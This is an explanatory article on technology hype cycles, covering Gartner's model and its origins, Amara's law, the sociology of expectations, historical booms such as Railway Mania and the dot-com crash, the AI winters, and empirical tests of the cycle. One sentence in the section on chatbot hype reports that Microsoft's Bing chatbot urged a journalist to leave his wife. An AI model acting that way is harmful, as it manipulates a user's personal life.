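# Technology hype cycles and the late evidence that shapes opinion of AI

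## Expectations, adoption and usefulness

Hype means expecting more of a technology than it can yet do. The hype cycle is a popular account of how people respond to new technologies. Interest in an invention rises quickly to a peak that the invention cannot yet justify, falls sharply as people become disappointed, and then recovers more slowly as working products come into routine use. Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm, has published charts of this cycle since 1995, and investors and journalists now apply its terms to almost any innovation.

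Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on the idea of a hype cycle. People who think AI is overrated point to high expectations and limited results, and predict a collapse. Those who think well of it answer that electricity and computers also took years to show up in the statistics. Both camps need evidence about what people expect of AI, how many of them use it and what they get out of it, all of which can change independently.

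### Three curves

Expectations are beliefs about what a technology will be worth in the future. Analysts measure them indirectly, through press coverage, share prices and surveys. Adoption is the share of possible users who have started using the technology. Usefulness is the measurable benefit, such as hours saved or output gained, minus the cost of buying and running the technology.

In an invented example, a hospital scheduling program is in its fourth year on sale. Two embarrassing failures turn the press against it, and its maker's share price halves. That same year, the proportion of hospitals using it rises from 10% to 18% because contracts from the previous year take effect. The average saving per hospital using it stays flat. Experienced users save more than before, but new users are still training their staff and save nothing. An article about the share price and one about the installations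 would both be accurate but would leave readers with opposite impressions.

Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The 60% figure measures intentions, so it is evidence of expectations, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast of use. Gartner also described the value that organisations get from AI as uneven, and predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls.

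A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, such as investment or an AI system's score on a benchmark (a standard test). A lagging indicator, such as national productivity figures, changes after the outcome has begun to change. The same measure can be either, depending on the outcome. The number of users lags behind investment but leads productivity, since an organisation has to install a tool before it can gain from it. Leading indicators give more false alarms, because a technology can attract heavy investment and never find a market. Lagging indicators are more reliable, but they may describe conditions that have since changed.

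That delay matters more when the technology is changing quickly. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it uses this ability to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. The leading developers release new versions every few months, so the products on the market may be quite different by the end of a two-year study.

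### How adoption spreads

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, rises steeply, then levels off as the supply of new users runs out. Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar, gave the standard account in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. He sorted adopters into five groups by when they adopt. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* lists them as innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%).

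According to Changing Minds' *Diffusion Curve*, the scheme assumes that adoption dates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and divides the groups by standard deviations from the average date. The percentages follow from that assumption rather than from survey findings. If the average adoption date is year 10 and the standard deviation is three years, innovators adopt before year 4, early adopters between years 4 and 7, the early majority between 7 and 10, the late majority between 10 and 13, and laggards after that. Plotting the running total of adopters produces the S-curve, with about 2.5% of eventual adopters having taken up the technology by year 4, 16% by year 7, half by year 10 and 84% by year 13.

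Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* defines Rogers's adopter groups as shares of the people who actually adopt a technology, correcting JoVE's description of them as shares of the population. It also notes wide disagreement about the exact proportions. Nobody can assign users to these groups with confidence until adoption has finished, because nobody knows the final total. A product that 5% of firms use today may be near the start of a long S-curve or close to its ceiling. More loosely, an early adopter is a person, firm or country that takes up a technology well before most others.

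A single adoption figure is hardest to interpret for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the textbook example. A factory that only installed electric lamps and one that rebuilt its production around electric motors would both count as adopters, but their results would be very different. The science writer Matt Ridley notes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors by 1885, yet electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. In what economists call the productivity J-curve, measured productivity first understates and later overstates the gains from such a technology.

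### From Fosdick's two lines to Gartner's one

The graph behind the hype cycle began as advice to managers of company computing departments. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, Fosdick (1992) drew one line, the "usability curve", to show a technology's spread, maturity and decline inside those departments. He drew another, "publicity velocity", to show public attention, which he proposed to gauge from the number of trade-press articles, the frequency of conferences, what industry analysts were saying and the wording of advertisements. Publicity peaked before most departments could use the technology and faded as use became common.

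Fosdick's clearest case was DB2, a database program that IBM announced in 1983 and released in 1985. He judged that it became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990. Public attention peaked from 1983 to 1985, and by the time 6,000 sites relied on DB2, conferences were focusing on newer products. Fosdick described a similar pattern with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that applied rules drawn from human specialists. In the mid-1980s, *Fortune* magazine predicted that they would transform commercial computing by 1990. They instead became a useful niche tool after the publicity had died down.

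Fosdick conceded that he could not verify his graph quantitatively, and a few histories of prominent software are weak evidence for a general pattern. He also gave no figure for what DB2 was worth to its 6,000 sites. His usability line combines adoption and benefit. This is reasonable for a database that companies kept paying for, but less reasonable for a tool that many people try and few rely on.

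Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, published "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle" in January 1995. She advised evaluating potentially high-impact technologies early and waiting to adopt those that promised only small improvements. Word Spy's dictionary entry for *hype cycle* traces her report to Howard Fosdick's earlier work, and Fosdick complains that Gartner often used his idea without crediting him. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Gartner's own guide to the method (Linden and Fenn, 2003), acknowledges "Howard Fosdick and others" in a parenthesis. Fenn's colleague Mark Raskino emphasized her own observations in an interview for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. He said Fenn noticed that new technologies would rise in the media, fall, often disappear, and then surface again a year or two later. The two accounts are compatible. Between 1992 and 1995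 the drawing changed, with Gartner merging attention and use into one line that rises, falls and rises again.

### The five phases

The line starts at the technology trigger, which Gartner now calls the innovation trigger. A breakthrough, a public demonstration or a product launch sets off publicity, usually before any usable product exists. Coverage then builds towards the peak of inflated expectations. Products at this stage are expensive first versions that need much customisation. Linden and Fenn mention Bluetooth headsets that cost $200 in 2002, although the chips inside would probably eventually cost about $5. Some firms run pilots, but most hold back. Gartner now says this period's success stories often come with "scores of failures".

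Those failures push the technology into the trough of disillusionment. The press loses interest, apart from a few cautionary tales, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors improve their products with help from their first customers. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products reach the market and a wider range of firms learns where the technology is useful. The plateau of productivity begins when mainstream adoption accelerates.

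Linden and Fenn (2003) estimate that adoption is often well below 5% of the potential market when a technology starts up the slope of enlightenment, and about 30% when it enters the plateau of productivity. On this account, the boom and the bust both happen while almost nobody uses the technology. AI agents fit this pattern poorly. Gartner (2025) placed them at the peak in August 2025, and fourteen months later it reported that 17% of organisations had already deployed them. Linden and Fenn do allow for "fast-runner" technologies, such as instant messaging, whose adoption takes off before the hype peaks or at the same time.

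### What the axes measure

The chart's labels have changed more than its shape. In 2003 the vertical axis was "visibility" and the horizontal axis "maturity". CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, in a passage written in Gartner's own voice, dates the change from "visibility" to "expectations" to 2009. Its stated reason is that a technology can be deep in the trough and still highly visible, because the press is reporting its failure. Raskino told The Irish Times that visibility was only a symptom, and that the axis stands for people's belief in a technology's "future expected value". The horizontal axis has changed too. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) describes the chart as relating expectations to the proven value of an innovation over time.

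The new vertical label is closer to what people mean by hype, but it is harder to check than a count of articles because expected future value has no agreed unit. Gartner also draws each technology on its own scale, so the heights of different dots cannot be compared. Linden and Fenn attribute the curve's first rise mainly to media speculation and the second mainly to better performance and growing adoption. The curve therefore begins by showing something like expectations and ends by showing something closer to adoption, and it does not measure benefit separately.

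Horizontal distance on the hype cycle does not correspond to a fixed number of years. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for the fastest technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for the slowest. Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Gartner now says three to five years is common. Its analysts separately estimate how long each technology will take to reach the plateau, because this can't be worked out from its position on the curve alone.

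Gartner's analysts use their judgement to agree on a technology's position on the hype cycle, after assessing its hype and maturity. Linden and Fenn explain that hype counts for more early on, when little else is known, and that evidence on performance and adoption counts for more later. According to Raskino, the inputs include stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients. A technology can be at different stages for different uses. In 2003, speech recognition was on the "slope of enlightenment" for call centres and in the "trough of disillusionment" for desktop computers.

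A technology's position near the peak or in the trough therefore mostly reflects expectations and is weak evidence about whether the technology works. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* puts generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content, past the peak, under a heading that places it in the trough. Yet Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* reports "continued, steady investment in and adoption of AI". If both descriptions are right, expectations of generative AI fell while organisations kept adopting AI.

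The blockchain critic David Gerard's more basic complaint is that the chart presumes recovery. Fosdick told managers to look for companies that had already used a technology successfully, and did not assume that every technology would get that far. Gartner's curve always shows a recovery, which makes it attractive to promoters of a struggling product. Gartner acknowledges that some innovations never complete the cycle, and the number that do is disputed.

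### Amara's law

Amara's law, an older and looser generalisation that often appears alongside the hype cycle, holds that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an engineer and forecaster who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, and died in 2007. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), opened with the law.

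It is uncertain when Amara first stated his law. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives 1978. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley that the idea was already old by then and had probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Amara did not name the law after himself and regarded it as an observation. He may not have been the first to have the idea. Futility Closet also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in 1965 of a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. According to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that used two years and ten years. Saffo credited Amara with stating the point crisply and tying it to business forecasting.

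Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces both errors to a habit of looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. MP3 compression made it easy to send music over a network, but there were no licences, payment systems or legal way to sell the files. Lawsuits and falling revenues followed, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the technology was overrated. Over the next two decades, streaming services changed how people find and pay for music. Few had foreseen this because it depended on so many separate decisions by other firms.

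Amara's law requires neither a peak nor a trough, though it is sometimes treated as a summary of the hype cycle. Suppose people expect a technology to add 10 units of benefit every year, while the true total grows as the square of the number of years. After five years they expect 50 units and have 25. After ten years both figures are 100. After twenty they expect 200 and have 400. Amara's law holds here even though expectations rise steadily, so cases that fit the law are not by themselves evidence for Gartner's curve.

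The law also doesn't define how long the short run is, which makes it hard to refute. Ridley proposes that forecasts are about right 15 years on, but this is his own rule of thumb. His examples are the internet, electricity and steam locomotives, all of which succeeded. When a technology fails, the early enthusiasts were wrong and there is no long-run effect to underestimate.

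## Why expectations rise and collapse

The hype cycle and Amara's law describe how opinion of a technology changes, but they don't explain why so many people become too hopeful at the same time, or why their confidence can disappear within months. Sociologists and economists have offered several explanations, and the railway, internet and AI booms of the past two centuries are good tests of them.

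### How promises turn into obligations

Developers of new technologies need money before they have much to show, so they raise it by describing what the technology will do later. Researchers who study these descriptions call their field the sociology of expectations. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, described expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future". On this view, a promise is more than a prediction because people hire staff, buy equipment and change their plans in response to it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises are especially important before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep paying for something not yet shown to be useful.

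Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, a process that later researchers call the promise-requirement cycle. Suppose a university laboratory announces a battery that could double the range of electric cars. A carmaker and a government ministry invest £10 million and, so that they can check progress, write into the contract that a cell must survive 1,000 charges by the end of the third year. Other laboratories notice the money and start their own battery projects, and each points to the others as proof that the field is serious. Several laboratories now have deadlines to meet because of the first one's announcement.

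At the end of the third year, the cell survives 600 charges. The funders can extend the deadline, settle for a more modest use or leave. If they leave, the laboratory loses the staff who might have reached 1,000. The other laboratories lose one of their best arguments, and their own funders ask harder questions. All this can happen while the cell is improving, since it may have survived only 200 charges the year before.

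Competition for money encourages even people who know better to exaggerate. If two teams expect a result in ten years and one promises it in five, the more careful team may get nothing. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a sceptical essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in about 2019, lists others who gain from bold claims, including university press offices, consultants, venture capitalists and websites that depend on page views. The Expectations Network, a research group founded in 2002, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to a field's eventual results.

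Financial markets speed up the process. The same essay summarises the economist Robert Shiller's account in *Irrational Exuberance* (2000). People take rising prices as evidence that prices will keep rising, so more of them buy, while the press supplies reasons for the increase. In a bust, falling prices cause further falls in the same way. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) sees a similar loop in AI, where he says the enormous investment both requires hype and adds to it.

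### Judging a technology without experience

These loops explain how hope spreads, but not why it outweighs caution at the start. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) proposes an answer. It distinguishes emotional expectations, which rest on beliefs and loose associations, from logical ones, which rest on specific reasoning about the near future. For example, "Digital money will free us from the banks" is an emotional expectation, while "This network will handle 1,000 payments a second by next year" is a logical one. Either kind can be positive or negative.

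Emotional expectations take little effort to form, spread quickly, differ widely from person to person and are easy to abandon. Logical expectations require time and prior knowledge, so they accumulate slowly, and they tend to converge. Shi and Herniman link the two kinds to a distinction from research on learning between "model-free" learning, which uses rough values drawn from past experience, and "model-based" learning, which works through the likely consequences of each choice and is slower but usually more accurate. The rough method is sensible when careful analysis would take a lot of effort and might reveal little. For example, somebody wondering in 1995 whether the internet would change shopping had very few online shops to examine.

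That explains why emotional expectations are common early on, but not why they are positive. For this, Shi and Herniman use prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. It predicts that people gamble when a gain is unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and are cautious when a gain is probable. An untested invention is like a lottery ticket. Once a first product exists, a moderate gain becomes more likely, so people become more careful and the more extravagant hopes start to look like failures.

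Shi and Herniman therefore predict that the emotional share of expectations will grow while hope is rising, and that the logical share will grow while it is falling. They tested this on impact investing, which directs capital towards social and environmental problems. They interviewed experts about events between 2005 and 2018 and coded each event by whether it might appeal to the public emotionally or logically. Positive emotional expectation peaked around 2009 and then subsided, while logical expectation rose steadily.

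Shi and Herniman call this test preliminary. The experts already knew the outcome, and people may remember a past boom as more emotional than it seemed at the time. Documents written during the boom would be better evidence. The theory treats the fall in expectations mainly as a result of learning, but investors can run out of money, or face higher interest rates, before they have learned much about the technology.

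### How chatbots became a sensation

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how chatbots attracted so much attention. He looked for recurring metaphors and stories in material from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to August 2024. The material consisted of the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; public statements by 17 prominent figures, mostly company heads, investors and researchers; and 86 articles from The New York Times, which he selected by hand from several hundred search results.

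Bareis argues that companies started the hype by presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge. An early ChatGPT page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the program had no access to outside information and often made things up. Meta's BlenderBot, released in August 2022, had also given wrong answers and flopped. According to Bareis, OpenAI knowingly released a flawed product to secure its market share and let the public find the faults.

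Prominent figures made the stakes sound enormous. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good", and Bill Gates compared AI with mobile phones and the internet. In 2023, technology figures and AI researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A second statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis counts these warnings as hype too, and argues that they drew attention away from existing problems such as misinformation and the concentration of AI in a few companies.

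The press spread these claims and added its own drama. The New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. It also described competition between companies as an arms race, though the companies' leaders were less fond of such language. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

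Bareis shows how this language circulated in one American newspaper. He acknowledges that he did not use investment data, so he cannot show that the language attracted funding. ChatGPT also gained 100 million users in about two months, so many readers could compare the coverage with their own experience of the product.

Bareis's definition of hype causes another difficulty because it requires claims to be both opportunistic and implausible. A researcher who sincerely fears a catastrophe is not obviously opportunistic, and whether the claim is implausible depends on what the technology goes on to do. His statement that language models are not designed for facts or logic describes the chatbots of 2022 much better than those of 2026.

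### Britain's Railway Mania

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and paid dividends of nearly 10% a year. Promoters of later lines encouraged investors to expect similar returns. This expectation had some basis, since interest rates were low by 1844 and the established lines were profitable. Railway share prices roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and the summer of 1845. At the end of 1843, the entire network was about 2,000 miles long. Between 1844 and 1847, Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised about 9,500 more miles.

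The way companies sold shares turned promises into financial obligations. An investor could typically buy a £100 share with a deposit of about £10, and the company would "call" for the rest as construction went on. Someone with £100 could therefore take on ten shares and owe another £900. This suited investors who planned to sell before the calls arrived.

Railway share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, and in October the Bank of England raised its interest rate. Shareholders still had to pay the remaining instalments on their shares, and some sold shares in one company to pay what they owed on another. Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or around 7% of national income, and a financial crisis followed in October of that year. In 1849, investigators found that George Hudson, the most celebrated railway promoter, had paid dividends out of capital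 to make his companies look profitable. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

Companies never built about a third of the authorised mileage, but they built some 6,000 miles of railway, and many of those lines still carry trains. Passenger journeys more than doubled, from about 30 million in 1845 to about 67 million in 1850, but many railway shareholders were ruined during those years. Investors had been wrong about profits, partly because new lines cost more than promised and competed with existing ones.

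### The internet and telecoms boom

Netscape, which made an early web browser, went public in August 1995, and its share price doubled on the first day. The Nasdaq index, which includes many American technology companies, rose from about 1,000 that summer to more than 5,000 in March 2000. Online retailers promised to displace ordinary shops. Their backers argued that the fastest-growing company would dominate its market, and that this justified spending heavily on advertising long before making any profit.

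Executives at WorldCom, which ran much of the internet's long-distance network, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. American telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after deregulation in 1996, mostly with borrowed money, and much of it paid for networks suited to the faster rate.

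The American central bank raised its main interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. In March 2000, Barron's magazine reported that 51 of 207 internet companies were likely to run out of cash within a year. These companies had planned to sell more shares when they needed money, so falling share prices cut off their funding. Pets.com, an online pet shop, raised $82.5 million by selling shares to the public in February 2000 and announced its closure in November. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after admitting to accounting fraud. By October 2002, the Nasdaq had fallen by 78%.

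Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001, but its annual sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001. Internet use also grew, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about 60% in 2002. Only a few per cent of the capacity of new long-distance fibre-optic cables was in use at the bottom of the market. Other companies later bought many of these cables cheaply and used them to carry video and other online services.

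### The AI winters

AI researchers call the periods when their funding collapsed "AI winters". Governments had paid for most of the early research, so the first winter consisted of cancelled grants. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

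American agencies had spent about $20 million on automatic translation by 1966, when a government-appointed committee reported that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Most of the funding then stopped. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had yet produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

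Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program choosing between ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences to consider. With twenty steps it has 100 billion billion, so a method that works on a small puzzle may be useless on a realistic problem. The council stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. The American military's research agency also cut its AI funding around 1974, partly because Congress had told it to focus on work with direct military value.

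Some of the work survived. In 1976, a program at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise about 1,000 spoken words. During the 1970s, researchers there also developed statistical methods that later became the basis of commercial dictation software.

Expert systems revived AI funding. From 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' computer orders, which saved an estimated tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan started a ten-year national programme in 1982, and the United States responded with one that cost about $1 billion. Other companies bought expensive computers designed to run AI software, hoping to repeat XCON's success.

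The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs. Many expert systems had also become expensive to maintain, because each new exception needed another rule and the rules interacted. The American military's research agency cut its AI funding again at about the same time. High maintenance costs limited the technology's usefulness, but cheaper hardware made the same software more affordable even as it bankrupted the specialist manufacturers.

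Rules like those in expert systems still help companies configure products and check loan applications. Research on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, also continued through the second winter. By the late 1990s, a neural network from Bell Labs was reading at least a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

### What a fall in price or funding measures

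A share's price depends on the future profits buyers expect. In a standard textbook formula, the price equals next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With a dividend of £5, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 6%, a share is worth £5 ÷ 0.02, or £250. If investors reduce their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth £5 ÷ 0.05, or £100. The price falls by 60% even though next year's dividend is the same and investors still expect dividends to grow.

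Share prices also leave out what customers gain. When two railways cut their fares to compete, passengers benefit while both companies' shareholders lose. Research funding is an even less direct measure, since it depends on political priorities and what officials think of a field.

Losses are also uncertain evidence of hype. The Issues in Science and Technology essay cited record losses at Uber and WeWork, and a 2017 loss of about $580 million at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as signs of hype. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023, but Uber made its first annual operating profit that year, and in 2024 two DeepMind scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins.

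When expectations for a technology collapse, the technology may indeed not be useful. The American translation committee had better evidence than a falling price, because it compared machines with human translators on speed, accuracy and cost. It was right about the systems of 1966, but it could not tell from that comparison what later methods would achieve.

### Research after the hype: stationary fuel cells

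Stationary fuel cells turn hydrogen or natural gas into electricity, and often heat, for buildings and power networks. Ruef and Markard (2010) studied what happened to them after press attention peaked in 2001. The German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published 120 articles on fuel cells that year, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Disappointment followed, as when Siemens and several electricity companies gave up a project in 2002 to combine a large fuel cell with a small gas turbine because nobody sold a suitable turbine.

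Ruef and Markard found that innovation activity continued largely unaffected after expectations dropped. The number of one-off conferences rose and fell with press coverage, peaking a year after the coverage did, but regular conference series, which need people to come back each year, continued.

Ruef and Markard explain this partly by separating expectations of different scope. Some concern a single project, others the technology as a whole, and the broadest concern society, such as the hope of an economy that runs on hydrogen. After 2001, people lowered their expectations of stationary fuel cells as a technology but kept the broader hopes that justified working on them. Promises made during the hype had also led to research programmes and regular meetings, which made it easier for newcomers to join and existing teams to continue. The European Union assigned an extra €2.8 billion to hydrogen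 and fuel cell projects for 2005 to 2015.

British AI research was much less protected in 1973, because a single council could withdraw much of its funding after one critical report. A field with several funders and a popular political goal can better survive disappointment. However, Ruef and Markard did not directly test how expectations affected research decisions. Although research on stationary fuel cells continued, they still supply a tiny share of the world's electricity.

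### Whether bubbles pay for useful things

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known defence of bubbles in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including those based on railways, mass-produced cars and computers. In her account, each begins with an "installation" period that ends in a financial frenzy and a crash. Governments then reform their institutions, and the benefits spread through the economy during a "deployment" period.

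On this view, the frenzy is useful because a network has no users until it is built, and cautious investors will not pay for a network without users. Speculators will, because they expect to sell their shares at a profit. The crash then makes the network cheaper to use. If a new owner buys a cable for £20 million that cost £100 million to build, they need to earn a return on only a fifth of the original cost and can charge customers less. Something like this happened to the fibre-optic networks after 2002.

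Critics reply that much of the spending is wasted. The economic historian Mark Casson estimated that about 13,000 miles of well-planned railway could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain had by 1914. Belgium began building a state-planned network in the 1830s, so railways could be built without a mania. Much of the money in the internet boom went on advertising for companies that soon disappeared, and that advertising left nothing for a new owner to use.

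Some heavily promoted technologies have produced little. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the American government spent more than $20 billion on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, after an official forecast in 2001 that the market would reach $1 trillion by 2015. When the essay appeared, the market for the most hyped nanomaterials was less than $5 billion. Perez's list consists of revolutions that succeeded, so generalizing from it risks survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted.

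Perez's argument is most convincing for long-lived assets that a new owner can put to a different use. Railway embankments and fibre-optic cables last for decades. AI companies spend much of their money on chips that become outdated within a few years, so a crash would leave less behind than the total spending suggests. Their buildings and grid connections would remain useful for longer.

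## How often technologies follow the hype cycle

Railways, internet companies and early AI all went through booms and busts, but historians pick such cases because the booms were famous. To find out how common the full cycle is, a researcher needs a list of technologies compiled before the outcomes were known, a way to measure expectations, and a rule for deciding when a technology has peaked, fallen and recovered. Most published tests lack at least one of these.

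### News counts and search requests

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Steinert and Leifer studied Gartner's charts for the energy and utility industries from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They checked Gartner's results for three of them: tidal power, photovoltaics (solar panels) and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest. The comparison led them to "strongly criticize" Gartner's approach and to recommend that it use an explicit mathematical model to place technologies on the curve.

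Three energy technologies cannot show how often others follow the cycle, but Steinert and Leifer also had a theoretical objection that applies to every technology. *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies* (Rantanen, 2016) explains why they considered the model unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. Gartner's curve adds a bell-shaped wave of hype to an S-shaped growth in maturity, but neither has a proper unit, so there is no correct way to add them.

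Suppose an analyst scores a technology's hype over five periods at 10, 60, 20, 5 and 0, and its maturity at 0, 5, 10, 40 and 60. Adding the two gives 10, 65, 30, 45 and 60, which resembles Gartner's curve. A second analyst uses the same scores but gives maturity half as much weight. The totals are then 10, 62.5, 25, 25 and 30, and most of the recovery disappears.

Rantanen avoided this problem in his own test, for a master's thesis in Finland, by using press coverage alone. He counted articles about 16 waste-management technologies and related concepts, such as landfill gas and waste incineration, from the earliest he could find to March 2015. Coverage of two of the 16 closely resembled the hype cycle in the United States, and coverage of a different two did in Germany. Brazil had too few articles to show a trend.

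Three more technologies may have been approaching a peak, so a later count could find more matches. Article counts are also unreliable. One story about mattress recycling in Connecticut appeared 356 times in the database within nine days. Rantanen wrote a program to remove such copies, but he could not adjust for growth in the total number of articles, which can make interest in almost any subject appear to rise.

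Some researchers have found closer matches. Alkemade and Suurs (2012) analysed several thousand events that expressed expectations about alternative fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Shi and Herniman report that the pair found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three technologies they studied. Rantanen describes the pattern as a rise in positive expectations, followed by a fall in those expectations, a rise in negative ones, or both. This supports the first half of the cycle. Eight years may be too short to observe the second half, since Gartner allowed its slowest technologies one or two decades.

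*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had had little success verifying the cycle. It proposed a theory of why such curves might occur, and found that research on organic light-emitting diodes, now common in phone screens, broadly fitted the theory. But a good fit would not prove that the technology had matured. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can produce the whole rise, fall and recovery of expectations.

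Technologies also differ widely in what happens after a peak. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". Like Ruef and Markard in their work on fuel cells, they found that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

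The histories of these three fields show how much a study's result can depend on when the study ends. Internet telephony became popular within a few years of Skype's launch in 2003. Gene therapy had a severe setback in 1999, when an 18-year-old died in an American trial, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. A study that ended in 2010 could easily have recorded gene therapy as a failure. The discoverers of high-temperature superconductors won a Nobel Prize in 1987, a year after the discovery, but the materials are still a specialised product.

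### Gartner's own charts

Gartner's archive covers more technologies. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's databases for evidence of hype cycles and found "incongruences" in its reports. They still thought hype was worth studying and proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies mature, such as the S-curve.

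Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, is more favourable, citing a study of 151 technologies as evidence that most pass through all five stages. In that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners*, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen calculated rankings from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts drew those charts on the assumption that technologies follow the cycle, so a technology's progress from one chart to the next can't show that the assumption is correct.

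The venture capitalist Michael Mullany used the same kind of evidence but reached the opposite conclusion. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he reviewed Gartner's 17 annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". The charts contained more than 200 technologies, and over 50 of them appeared in only one year. Mullany found just a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved through the phases roughly as expected. Gartner missed many of the period's most important technologies early on.

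A technology that disappears from a chart may have failed, become too ordinary to count as emerging, or moved to a more specialised chart. IndustryWeek's *Cloud Computing at Peak of its 'Hype Cycle'* (2009) reported that Gartner assessed 1,650 technologies in 79 areas that year, far more than could fit on the chart Mullany used. Some technologies also change their names, so anyone tracking the names could count one technology as a failure and an unrelated success. Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that companies once sold software over the internet as "application software provider" services and now call it "software as a service".

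Gartner uses the label "obsolete before plateau" for innovations it expects to fail or be overtaken. The label records a forecast, so readers can't use it to learn what became of every technology that vanished. New arrivals are equally hard to interpret. Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been at the peak. They may have skipped the peak, or Gartner may have failed to record it.

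Mullany's review is better evidence about Gartner's record than about technologies in general, because it repeats any mistakes the analysts made in placing technologies on the cycle. Still, Gartner's analysts knew the cycle well and had good reason to notice technologies that followed it, so finding only a handful of clear examples is some evidence against the model.

### Remembering the successes

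Mullany suggests two biases that may explain why the hype cycle is popular even if so few technologies complete it. Hindsight bias makes people remember past predictions as more accurate than they were. Survivorship bias makes successes easier to recall than failures, because people still use the successes every day.

The second effect can be large. Suppose 100 technologies fell into a trough and 40 recovered. Years later, someone listing them from memory recalls 36 of the 40 successes but only 6 of the 60 failures. The recovery rate on that list is 86% (36 of 42), while the true rate is 40%. Adding more remembered examples would not help, because they would have the same bias.

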